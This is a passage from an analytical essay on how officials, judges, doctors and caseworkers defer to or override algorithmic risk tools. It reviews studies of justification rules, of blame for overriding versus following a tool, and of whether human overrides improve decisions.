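Albright also cites David Hausman, who found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's release rate fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman, unlike Albright, couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

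Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to override a recommendation. If the effort of giving a reason were all that mattered, only judges who were almost exactly undecided would have changed their minds, and it is hard to believe that this describes 15% of cases. That effort was probably a minor part of the effect. Making judges tell an official that they are departing from the state's policy might matter more, but Albright can't separate its effect from the recommendation's because the two were introduced together and applied to the same defendants.

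### Back to old habits

Albright's data stop two years after the law. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson followed Kentucky for longer, using more than a million criminal cases. She found that the law substantially changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial. Both changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased.

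The two studies are compatible. Some defendants could have afforded bail, so when a judge stops requiring it from them, the bail statistics change but the number of people in jail does not. A two-year average is also weak evidence of what happens in the fifth year.

Stevenson's finding suggests that a default and a small demand for reasons may not change decisions permanently. It is unclear why the effect faded. Saying "flight risk" may have become routine for judges, as typing something into the box did for doctors who dismissed drug warnings. Judges may also have found that the legislature offered less protection than they had expected once defendants they had released started missing court dates. Or the law may have had its effect mostly because it was new and widely discussed.

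In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that reforms meant to keep low-risk offenders out of custody had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia. But some judges followed the recommendations closely while others largely ignored them, so a statewide average hides most of the differences between judges who had the same rule and the same tool.

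### New York's rule for denying parole

New York's parole board uses scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, to help decide whether people serving open-ended sentences can leave prison once they have served the minimum. Under a state regulation that took effect in September 2017, if the board departs from a score in denying release, it must name the scale and "provide an individualized reason for such departure". The regulation doesn't require this when the board releases someone despite a high score.

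This is an asymmetric justification rule that protects the person being judged. Without it, a board member concerned mainly with her own position has good reason to say no, because a denial rarely looks like a mistake. Having to justify denials counteracts that incentive. In the earlier model, such a burden can improve decisions when it applies to the choice officials make too readily, which here is probably denial.

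The rule has a large gap, though, because state law allows the board to deny parole for reasons other than risk, such as that release would make light of the crime. When applicants with low risk scores appeal, the board's appeals unit often answers that the board accepted the scores and denied release on these other grounds, so it had no departure to explain. An applicant with low scores can therefore be denied parole based only on a crime he committed 30 years ago.

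The regulation also does not help people whose scores are wrongly high. Before it took effect, the board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, whom COMPAS had rated high risk despite his almost perfect record of rehabilitation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that a staff member had answered one of the tool's questions wrongly. A denial that is consistent with the scores is not a departure, so the 2017 regulation would not have required the board to explain it.

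The board released a larger share of applicants after 2017. But the governor had also appointed several new commissioners that year, and campaigners were pressing the board to release more elderly prisoners. The regulation may have helped, but the release rate isn't enough to tell how much.

### Federal sentences and the PROTECT Act

Since 1987, US federal judges have sentenced offenders under guidelines that combine the seriousness of the offence with the offender's criminal record to produce a range of months, such as 51 to 63. Given that range, a judge who imposed 40 months had to give a specific reason for the departure, while one who imposed 57 had to give only general reasons. When a range was more than 24 months wide, judges who sentenced within it also had to explain why they chose that point.

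In April 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which was mainly about crimes against children but also made it harder to depart from the federal sentencing guidelines. Judges had to write down specific reasons for a departure, and courts had to send the case documents to the US Sentencing Commission within 30 days, where Congress could ask for them. Appeal courts had to examine departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting data on individual judges could look like an attempt to intimidate them.

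According to the Commission's annual statistics, the share of sentences within the guideline range rose from about 65% in fiscal year 2002 to about 72% in 2004. The share below the range, excluding sentences reduced because the offender helped prosecutors, fell from about 17% to under 12%. Prosecutors had sponsored more than half of these remaining below-range sentences.

In January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were advisory. It struck down the tougher appeal standard but left in place the duty to give specific written reasons.

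| Fiscal year | Sentences within the range | Status of the guidelines | What a judge who departed faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 65% | Binding | Specific reasons in open court, and deferential review on appeal |
| 2004, until late June | About 72% | Binding | Specific written reasons, reports that Congress could see, and fresh review on appeal |
| 2006 | About 62% | Advisory | Specific written reasons, reports to the Commission, and review for reasonableness |

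The share of sentences within the range rose after 2003, but the table gives little evidence that stricter demands for reasons caused the rise. Judges had to give reasons in all three periods. They wrote them in both 2004 and 2006, but the share within the range was ten points lower in 2006. This suggests that written reasons alone didn't keep judges within the range, and that the prospect of a higher court rejecting those reasons mattered more.

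Even this inference is rough. Congress also restricted the permissible grounds for departure in 2003, at first mainly for sexual offences and crimes against children, and the Commission soon narrowed them in other cases. The Justice Department told prosecutors to report certain lenient sentences. Any of these changes could have reduced departures, and *Booker* changed both the legal status of the guidelines and the review of sentences.

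Better evidence that the recommended range itself affects sentences comes from Maryland, where Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the guideline range. As Albright describes their 2012 study, ranges that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences. The mistakes changed the range but not the facts of the case, so they worked somewhat like the incorrect scores in Allegheny County. However, the errors influenced the judges at least to some extent, while the call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

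### The Social Security judges who allowed too many claims

Administrative law judges at the US Social Security Administration hear appeals from people who have been refused disability benefits. In the early 1980s, the agency made one kind of decision riskier for these judges without asking them to write anything extra. Congress had directed the agency in 1980, through an amendment named after Senator Henry Bellmon, to start reviewing more of the judges' decisions on its own initiative.

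The agency chose which judges to review partly by how often they ruled for claimants. It began with those who allowed 70% or more of claims and examined their allowances. Reviewing allowances made sense because claimants appeal only denials, so wrongly granted benefits would seldom come to light without some review.

The judges' association sued. In 1984 a federal district court in Washington, in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*, found that the agency's relentless focus on allowance rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". It also found that the agency's talk of "targeting" and "behavior modification" could have tended to corrupt the judges' independence. The court concluded that the program violated the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, if not a specific provision. It issued no injunction because the agency had already shifted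 its focus.

The Bellmon review is the closest of these cases to the monthly sheet in Dana's office. No tool recommended decisions in individual cases, but a judge knew that each additional allowance would raise the allowance rate that had attracted attention. She already had to write a reasoned decision whether the claimant won or lost, so any pressure came from the selective review, not from the demand for reasons.

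The court made findings about the atmosphere and its possible effect on judges, but it did not count the claimants who lost because a judge was worried about her allowance rate. Such a count would be hard to make, because a judge under review can protect herself in two ways. She can refuse borderline claims, or she can keep allowing them and write decisions that are harder to reverse. The first harms claimants who deserve benefits, while the second is what a defender of the program would want. By reviewing a random sample of allowances from every judge, the agency could have found errors without telling particular judges that they were allowing too many claims.

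## Who is blamed when a decision goes wrong?

The Social Security judges knew what would attract their agency's attention, but most officials have to guess how a supervisor, a court or a newspaper would treat their mistakes. How far they defer to an algorithm to protect themselves depends on the treatment they expect.

The claim is that people blame an official more for wrongly overriding a tool than for wrongly following it. Suppose two caseworkers screen out similar reports, one following the tool's recommendation and the other overriding it, and in both cases the child ends up in hospital. The decision and the harm are the same, but the caseworker who overrode the tool would get more blame.

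Comparing both caseworkers with a third, who makes the same mistake in a county with no tool, would show where the difference in blame comes from. If people blame the follower less than the third caseworker, the tool protects officials who follow it, and if they blame the overrider more, they are penalizing her for overriding it. Protection alone leaves an official who trusts her own judgment no worse off than before the office bought the tool, but a penalty makes independent judgment riskier.

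### Why unusual choices attract blame

The usual psychological explanation comes from *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986), which argues that people judge an event afterwards by comparing it with the alternatives that come to mind. An event seems abnormal if people can easily imagine it happening differently. In the paper's best-known example, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a lift, and the man robs him. Asked who would regret it more, 88% of people chose Mr Jones. He lost no more than Mr Smith, but it is easier to imagine Mr Jones driving past.

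Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, combined 35 experiments with 3,332 participants. On average, reactions to bad outcomes were 0.6 standard deviations stronger after exceptional behavior than after routine behavior, a medium to strong effect. The effect was larger when the routine was also the status quo. It was three times as large in studies that presented both people side by side, as in the hitchhiker example, but that design probably exaggerates the effect by drawing attention to the contrast.

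Most of these experiments asked about regret, and the routine was a person's own habit. *A Tale of 2 Curries* (1992) studied a situation closer to that of an official under investigation. Participants judged the people who caused an accident more negligent, and fined them more, when exceptional circumstances had preceded it.

Applying this to overrides is an inference, but a natural one. In an office where staff follow 95% of recommendations, an override is exceptional. The alternative is also very easy to imagine, because the words "recommended: investigate" appear above Dana's decision in the file.

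If this is right, blame should depend on what colleagues usually do. *Norm theory and the action-effect*, by Feldman and Albarracín, found in four experiments that social norms affected how much regret people attached to acting or not acting. A form that makes overrides rarer could therefore make the remaining ones look worse.

### What mock jurors and judges decide

Much of the early evidence comes from accounting. Audit firms had begun to use decision aids, such as programs that estimate how likely a set of accounts is to contain an error, partly to have a standard they could defend in court. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) warned in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes* that failing to follow such a standard might itself have serious consequences.

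In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) had American trial judges read about an auditor accused of missing an error. The judges held the auditor no less liable if he had fully used an aid that also missed the error than if he had no aid. They held him more liable if he had only partially used one. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) also considered the aid's reliability in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability*. When the aid was highly reliable, mock jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible than one who relied on it.

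Most of the medical experiments find that doctors who follow a computer's advice are blamed less, but they differ on why. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) had 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose decision turned out badly. He had agreed with a computer's advice, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or had no computer. Participants found him less at fault if he had followed the advice, whether or not he agreed with it, and about equally at fault if he had defied it or had no computer. This gives doctors an incentive to follow advice they disagree with, which is defensive deference. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates but predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately, which suggests that future doctors understand this incentive before they start work.

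According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a team led by Michael Bernstein presented more than 1,300 people with cases in which a radiologist had missed something and the patient had sued. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read that an AI had missed it too, some read that the AI had found it, and the rest read nothing about AI.

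| Compared with a professional who had no tool | One who followed a tool that was wrong | One who departed from a tool that was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Anderson and colleagues** (trial judges, auditing) | No less liable | More liable, for partial use |
| **Pezzo and Pezzo** (students, medicine) | Less at fault | About equally at fault |
| **Bernstein's team** (mock jurors, brain bleed) | 50% sided with the patient, against 56% | Nearly 75% sided with the patient, against 56% |

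Pezzo and Pezzo found that following a tool's advice shielded decision-makers from blame but that overriding it brought no penalty, whereas Anderson and colleagues found only a penalty for overriding. Bernstein's result looks mostly like a penalty, since agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist by six points and disagreeing hurt him by nearly twenty. Every row has the same kind of gap between follower and overrider, but only the first and last rows suggest that a tool leaves staff who use their own judgment worse off than before.

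A more realistic study found a weaker effect. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, mailed a DVD of a malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis, in some versions with the help of a points score. In the conference abstract, ignoring a high score made a verdict against the doctor more likely. But in the published article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), the aid had no influence on the verdict, and jurors cared about whether the operation fitted the symptoms. In both reports, jurors who found the doctor liable wanted to punish him more if he had gone against the score. Overriding an aid may therefore affect the size of the penalty more than the finding of fault, at least when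 jurors have the other evidence from a full trial.

### When harsher judgment is reasonable

None of these comparisons can hold everything equal, because the AI's finding also differs between the cases. A radiologist who misses a bleed after disagreeing with the AI has missed something the AI detected, which is some evidence that the bleed was visible. A juror who blames her more than a radiologist who missed a bleed along with the AI need not be biased.

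How much evidence a flag provides depends on how often the tool raises false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and a tool flags 90 of them along with 900 healthy scans. A radiologist who looks at a flagged scan and sees nothing wrong will usually be right, because 900 of the 990 flagged scans are healthy. But a jury considers only one scan, which everyone now knows showed a bleed, and doesn't see the 900 flagged scans where ignoring the tool was correct.

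Jurors seem to take an AI's error rate into account when they are told it. Brown University reports that when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear is wrong. Bernstein says that knowing about AI's errors also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. He suspects that many people otherwise assume the AI is always right. An investigation that reports only the tool's recommendation does not correct that assumption.

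An official's risk of blame also depends on how likely harm is in the first place. In the brain bleed case, jurors were about one and a half times as likely to find against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. If those odds carried over to Dana's office, overriding would lower her risk of blame only if it cut the risk of harm by more than a third. If following the tool carried a 9% risk of harm, overriding would have to bring it below 6%. As in the earlier model, the difference in blame would sway only officials who think the tool is slightly wrong.

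### When the advice is itself unusual

In most of these experiments, departing from the tool also meant doing something that looked careless. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) separated the two. Participants read about a doctor who consulted an AI about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

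Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers asked doctors as well as members of the public.

| What the AI advised and what the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
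|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, standard dose given | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose advised, high dose given | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| High dose advised, high dose given | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| High dose advised, standard dose given | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Doctors were rated best when they followed conventional advice and usually worst when they rejected it, which went against both the AI and standard practice. When the AI gave unusual advice, doctors gained little or nothing by following it, and giving the standard treatment instead didn't clearly protect them either. In 2020 the American participants slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the unusually high dose, but in the three later samples the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent.

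The table also allows a rough estimate of how much each factor mattered. Averaged over both kinds of advice, following the AI added 1.2 points in 2020 and giving the standard dose added 0.7. Three years later, the figures for Americans were 0.4 and 0.3. The pattern survived, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7. People may have become less impressed by AI, though the question was also worded slightly differently. For the German public, the dose mattered a little more than following the AI.

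The German doctors were more lenient overall, and they were as forgiving of a colleague who accepted the high dose as of one who accepted the standard dose. That could matter a great deal in a court that relies on doctors' opinions. But the sample was only 248 doctors, all from university hospitals, and few would have had the experience of an expert witness.

Public bodies mostly use tools that recommend familiar actions, such as an investigation or a release on ordinary terms. Staff who follow these recommendations are therefore in the same position as the doctor who gave the recommended standard dose. They would be less protected from blame if the tool recommended something the office rarely does, such as releasing a defendant charged with murder.

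### Do people judge public officials in the same way?

Unlike a radiologist reading a scan, a bail judge predicts how a person will behave, and the public may already have opinions about whether judges are too soft or too harsh. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether people blame judges more for disagreeing with an algorithm and less for agreeing with it. They ran two survey experiments on three representative samples of Americans and found neither tendency in general. Advice from an algorithm also affected blame no more than advice from other sources.

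People who generally trusted elites did blame the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. People also blamed a judge more if they thought she had abdicated her responsibility by agreeing with it, so following a recommendation can also attract blame.

This is a reason not to apply the medical results directly to courts and welfare offices. It also complicates the argument that a recommendation to release protects Kentucky's bail judges from blame. Judges may believe they are protected, and act on that belief, even if the public would blame them anyway. Survey participants also have nothing at stake, and a judge has more to fear from a campaign advertisement or a victim's family than from the average respondent.

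### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, describes a different pattern, in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had only limited control over. Her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this human operator to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash, except that the operator protects the reputation of the system rather than the people inside.

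One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck at another plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on. Many accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' errors.

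Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Press coverage focused on the pilots. Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when flying was especially difficult.

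In both cases, the crews acted on poor information from their machines, not on a recommendation, and their actions made things worse. Rafaela Vasquez is a clearer example of someone who was blamed after letting the machine decide. She was the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had detected the woman but failed to identify her as a pedestrian in time, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Vasquez was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

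### How followers can be shielded and still take the blame

The jury experiments compare a person who followed the tool with one who didn't, while Elish compares a person with the companies and institutions that built and ran the system. A follower can therefore get less blame than an overrider and still get more than the office that bought a faulty tool.

In Bernstein's experiment, when the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, half of the mock jurors found against the radiologist. They could not find against the company that made the AI or the hospital that chose it. Many real proceedings are similarly narrow, because somebody has sued a doctor or accused a caseworker, and the question is what the doctor or caseworker did.

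Whether people are blamed for following an algorithm's recommendation depends on who is judging. A manager who bought the tool to make decisions more consistent has little reason to punish staff for following it. At naviHealth, according to STAT, managers could discipline employees who strayed too far from its predictions. Jurors judge an individual and may treat the machine as a second opinion. Reporters often start with the last person to touch the case. An inquiry with time and the power to obtain documents can also examine the decisions of more senior people. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income data to accuse welfare recipients of owing money, directed its strongest criticism at ministers and senior officials in its 2023 report.

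Blame also depends on whether the official was formally free to override. Spanish police officers couldn't lower a VioGén rating, so it would be odd to blame one of them for needless protection that the rating led to. An official who could have clicked "reject" is much easier to blame, because anyone can ask why she didn't. Vasquez's freedom to take the wheel was the basis of the case against her.

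An asymmetric justification rule formally preserves this freedom but makes it burdensome to use. Dana can get into trouble for overriding a correct recommendation, and if she follows a wrong one, the office can say the decision was hers. Doctors recognise the problem. One physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a psychiatrist who trusts a machine's assessment of a patient who then commits suicide, and concluded that the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Others worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with the machine. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, doctors could face a lawsuit for following a flawed recommendation and may become liable for ignoring a good one.

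### Nurses, auditors and the fear of discipline

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article by Lisa Bannon, describes two cases. In the first, an alert at a California hospital suggested that a cancer patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse with 15 years' experience, was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient's type of leukaemia could explain the blood results that had probably triggered it. Hospital rules required a blood test when the system flagged a patient. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test showed that he didn't have sepsis.

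By her own account, the nurse deferred to the alert defensively. Her account is evidence of what she feared, but because she followed the alert, nobody found out what the hospital would have done if she hadn't. Following it led to a needless blood test, which is much less harmful than ignoring a correct alert could be. The hospital's rule might be sensible even if it occasionally overrules good nurses.

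The other nurse worked on a telephone advice line at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. A man called with a cough, chest pain and fever. She kept to the software's options and arranged a phone appointment with a doctor instead of sending him to an emergency department. He later died, and an arbitrator found her negligent.

Bannon also cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in a patient's interest. Of these, 17% could override it themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to override it. The union campaigns against such systems, and nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to answer, so the proportions may not hold for nurses in general.

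Fear of litigation can change decisions even without a rule. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) gave 118 audit practitioners a case and a decision aid that made an unrealistic recommendation. Those facing a high risk of a lawsuit relied on the aid more. Auditors who relied on it heavily tended to have little confidence in their final decisions but thought the aid would help them in court.

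The fear can also fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated a tool for prioritising chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and concluded that liability would be no more of a problem than before. They could justify their decisions because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software couldn't.

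### The written reason as evidence

An official who overrides a tool without writing down a reason may still leave evidence, because the tool's output may stay on file. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. If the AI marked an abnormality that the radiologist's report doesn't mention, a lawyer will ask why, and a written reason may be the only explanation recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

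How well a written record protects Dana depends on what it contains. Suppose she overrides a recommendation to investigate and writes, "Caller is in a custody dispute. Report not credible." If the child is later hurt, this entry will be used against her. It proves that she knew about the allegation and suggests that she dismissed it because of who made it. Suppose instead she writes, "Rang the school at 2.15. Teacher saw the child today and has no concerns. Two earlier reports by the same caller were unfounded." This also proves that she knew about the allegation, but it shows that she checked it and found information the tool didn't have. The second entry might take her an extra fifteen minutes, mostly on the phone to the school.

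One experiment suggests that radiologists are blamed less for a missed finding when there are signs that they checked the scan independently. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, describes a follow-up by Bernstein's group with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI again found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's finding. The 53% is about the same as the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, so a first reading without AI may remove most of the extra blame, though the two figures come from separate samples.

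The researchers changed the order of work and didn't change what was written down, so the experiment doesn't show that a written reason protects anyone. However, a real jury would learn about the first reading only if someone had recorded it. Reading every scan twice takes time, but Grayson Baird, a co-author, thinks that without the second reading radiologists have a strong incentive to agree with the AI and order follow-up tests, and that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort.

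The reasons screeners record can also become evidence against the office. If forty screeners have written that the tool confuses families with the same surname, another screener can cite their entries to defend her override, and a family harmed by the tool could cite them to show that the office knew about the fault and did not fix it. An office that collects reasons but never reads them may therefore be easier to blame than one that never asked for them.

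The follower's file contains no such material, which protects her only until someone asks what she did before accepting the recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions an opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. That article advises clinicians to record why they accept a recommendation as well as why they reject one, and to give a reason for accepting it other than that the system produced it. Such a note would help a doctor who had examined the patient and agreed with the system, but a doctor who had simply clicked "accept" would have to invent a reason or admit that she didn't have one.

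## Are overrides poor enough to justify making them harder?

An official who overrides a tool takes on extra work and often a greater risk of blame. A defender of asymmetric justification rules can accept this and still argue that most overrides are mistakes, so an office should want fewer of them. Decades of research on prediction support this argument, though none of it tested an override form.

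### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic account of when to depart from a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and a 1957 paper. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then depart from the formula, which ignores broken legs only because they are so rare that none occurred among the few hundred people whose behavior it summarizes.

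A broken leg is a good reason to override because anyone can check it, it nearly always keeps people at home, and you don't need a psychological theory to see why. Most things that make a case feel exceptional are weaker reasons. Suppose a child welfare tool recommends no investigation in 100 cases and is wrong in 10 of them. The caller sounds frightened in 2 of those 10 cases and in 9 of the other 90. Fear is twice as common where the tool is wrong, but a screener who investigated whenever a caller sounded frightened would correct 2 errors and make 9 new ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a sign has to be more than nine times as common among the wrong recommendations as among the right ones to justify an override. This threshold rises with the tool's accuracy.

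In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that people who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, or "broken legs". They had plenty of evidence that unaided judgment is poor. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss parole in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer assessed each prisoner before the board decided. The interviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with how parolees behaved after release (0.06). Three facts on file (the type of offence, past convictions and violations of prison rules) had a higher but still weak correlation (0.22). Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies comparing mental health practitioners with statistical methods, and in the most rigorous comparisons the statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

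These practitioners worked without the formula, so the results don't show what happens when people see its answer and can reject it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) that comes closer to testing this. Participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did much worse than the algorithm alone.

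### Bail judges who overrode a tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough study of real overrides. It examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithmic tool rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone with a 6, about 16% of cases. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

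A judge who releases fewer people may have fewer problems with them even if she is bad at predicting who is risky, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Within a shift, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, and some of them released nearly everyone at a given level of risk. The researchers used those lenient judges' results to estimate how everyone at that level would have behaved if released.

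They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. That share was 15.9%, and they estimate it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. If the 14.7% estimate is right (it could easily be off by a point or more), the detained defendants were on average less risky than the released ones.

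The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They also tended to do better on racial fairness, which the researchers measured by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble.

The good judges didn't override less often than the others, and they used the tool's inputs, such as past convictions, in much the same way. According to Angelova and colleagues, the difference probably lies in how judges used information the tool lacked. The weaker judges were less willing than the good ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release defendants whose reports contained warnings from a pretrial officer, which did predict trouble. They also relied more on money bail, while the good judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for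 drug and alcohol problems.

Weaker judges also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release from an earlier charge, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The good judges' rate barely moved. Another person's arrest is not the kind of evidence about the defendant at hand that would justify an override under Meehl's broken-leg exception.

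### Hiring managers and probation officers

Managers who overrule hiring tests seem to do no better. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, which matters in jobs where training takes up much of a typical worker's time with the firm. Managers who often chose lower-scoring applicants over available higher-scoring ones had recruits who left sooner.

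In these firms, a manager who often overrode the test was probably overriding it badly. Among the bail judges, how often a judge overrode the tool was not significantly linked to how well she did. A monthly sheet like the one in Dana's office could therefore help managers find the people with the worst judgment in one workplace but be useless for that purpose in another.

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* by Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020), looked at 259,571 people on federal supervision in the community in the United States. Probation officers assess each person with a risk tool and can then override the result by moving the person to a different category. Nearly all the overrides were upward, and many put people into the highest supervision categories, especially people convicted of sex offences. The new categories predicted reoffending less well than the tool's own.

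Some of the fault may lie with policy rather than the officers. An earlier study of the same system, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, explains that judicial policy lets officers override the tool for certain reasons, such as a sex offence, persistent violence or mental health problems. A sex offence is on the person's record, so an officer who raises the risk category because of it adds no special knowledge of the individual. Policymakers may also accept worse predictions because they care far more about preventing another sex offence than an ordinary rearrest.

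In the bail study, judges' lenient and harsh overrides were about equally common, because judges overrode the rarer detention recommendations at a much higher rate. But the pretrial officers who prepared the reports could also recommend an override, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always recommending something harsher than the tool had. The approval rule was meant as a check, but it didn't prevent the officers' overrides from being mostly harsh, perhaps because supervisors feared the same headlines as the officers. If an office's problem is excessive severity, it has a better case for a burden on harsh overrides than for one on all overrides.

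### Whom the burden would deter

These studies are good evidence that many overrides are poor, but they don't show that requiring justification would get rid of the poor ones. In the earlier model, placing the same burden on every override deters officials who are nearly undecided, and they aren't necessarily the ones who are wrong. A judge who has just dealt with a violent case may feel quite certain that the next defendant is dangerous. A more careful judge, who has noticed that a defendant has a place in a treatment program, may be less sure that this matters, and so would be more discouraged by having to fill out a form.

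Having to write a reason might help if the true reason is embarrassing. A judge can hardly write that she is detaining a man because somebody else committed a murder last week, but she could write "risk to the community" and may sincerely believe it.

An office could try to let its best staff override without giving a reason, but it would first have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, yet caution that their estimates are too noisy to reliably pick out individual judges. They found no significant link between skill and experience, political party or a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be among the good judges, but a court can't reasonably exempt everyone else on that basis. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, but an office could learn this about its own staff only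 after years of recording outcomes.

The good group is also small, since ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and *Man and machine* treats the study's evidence on how they use information as suggestive. Still, Angelova and colleagues cite other research that points in the same direction. Doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every group of decision-makers. They suggest teaching judges which information to use, telling them what happened to the defendants they released, and giving the tool the useful facts that only the good judges now consider.

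Pressure to follow a tool can also fail to improve results, as it did with the bail judges facing re-election.

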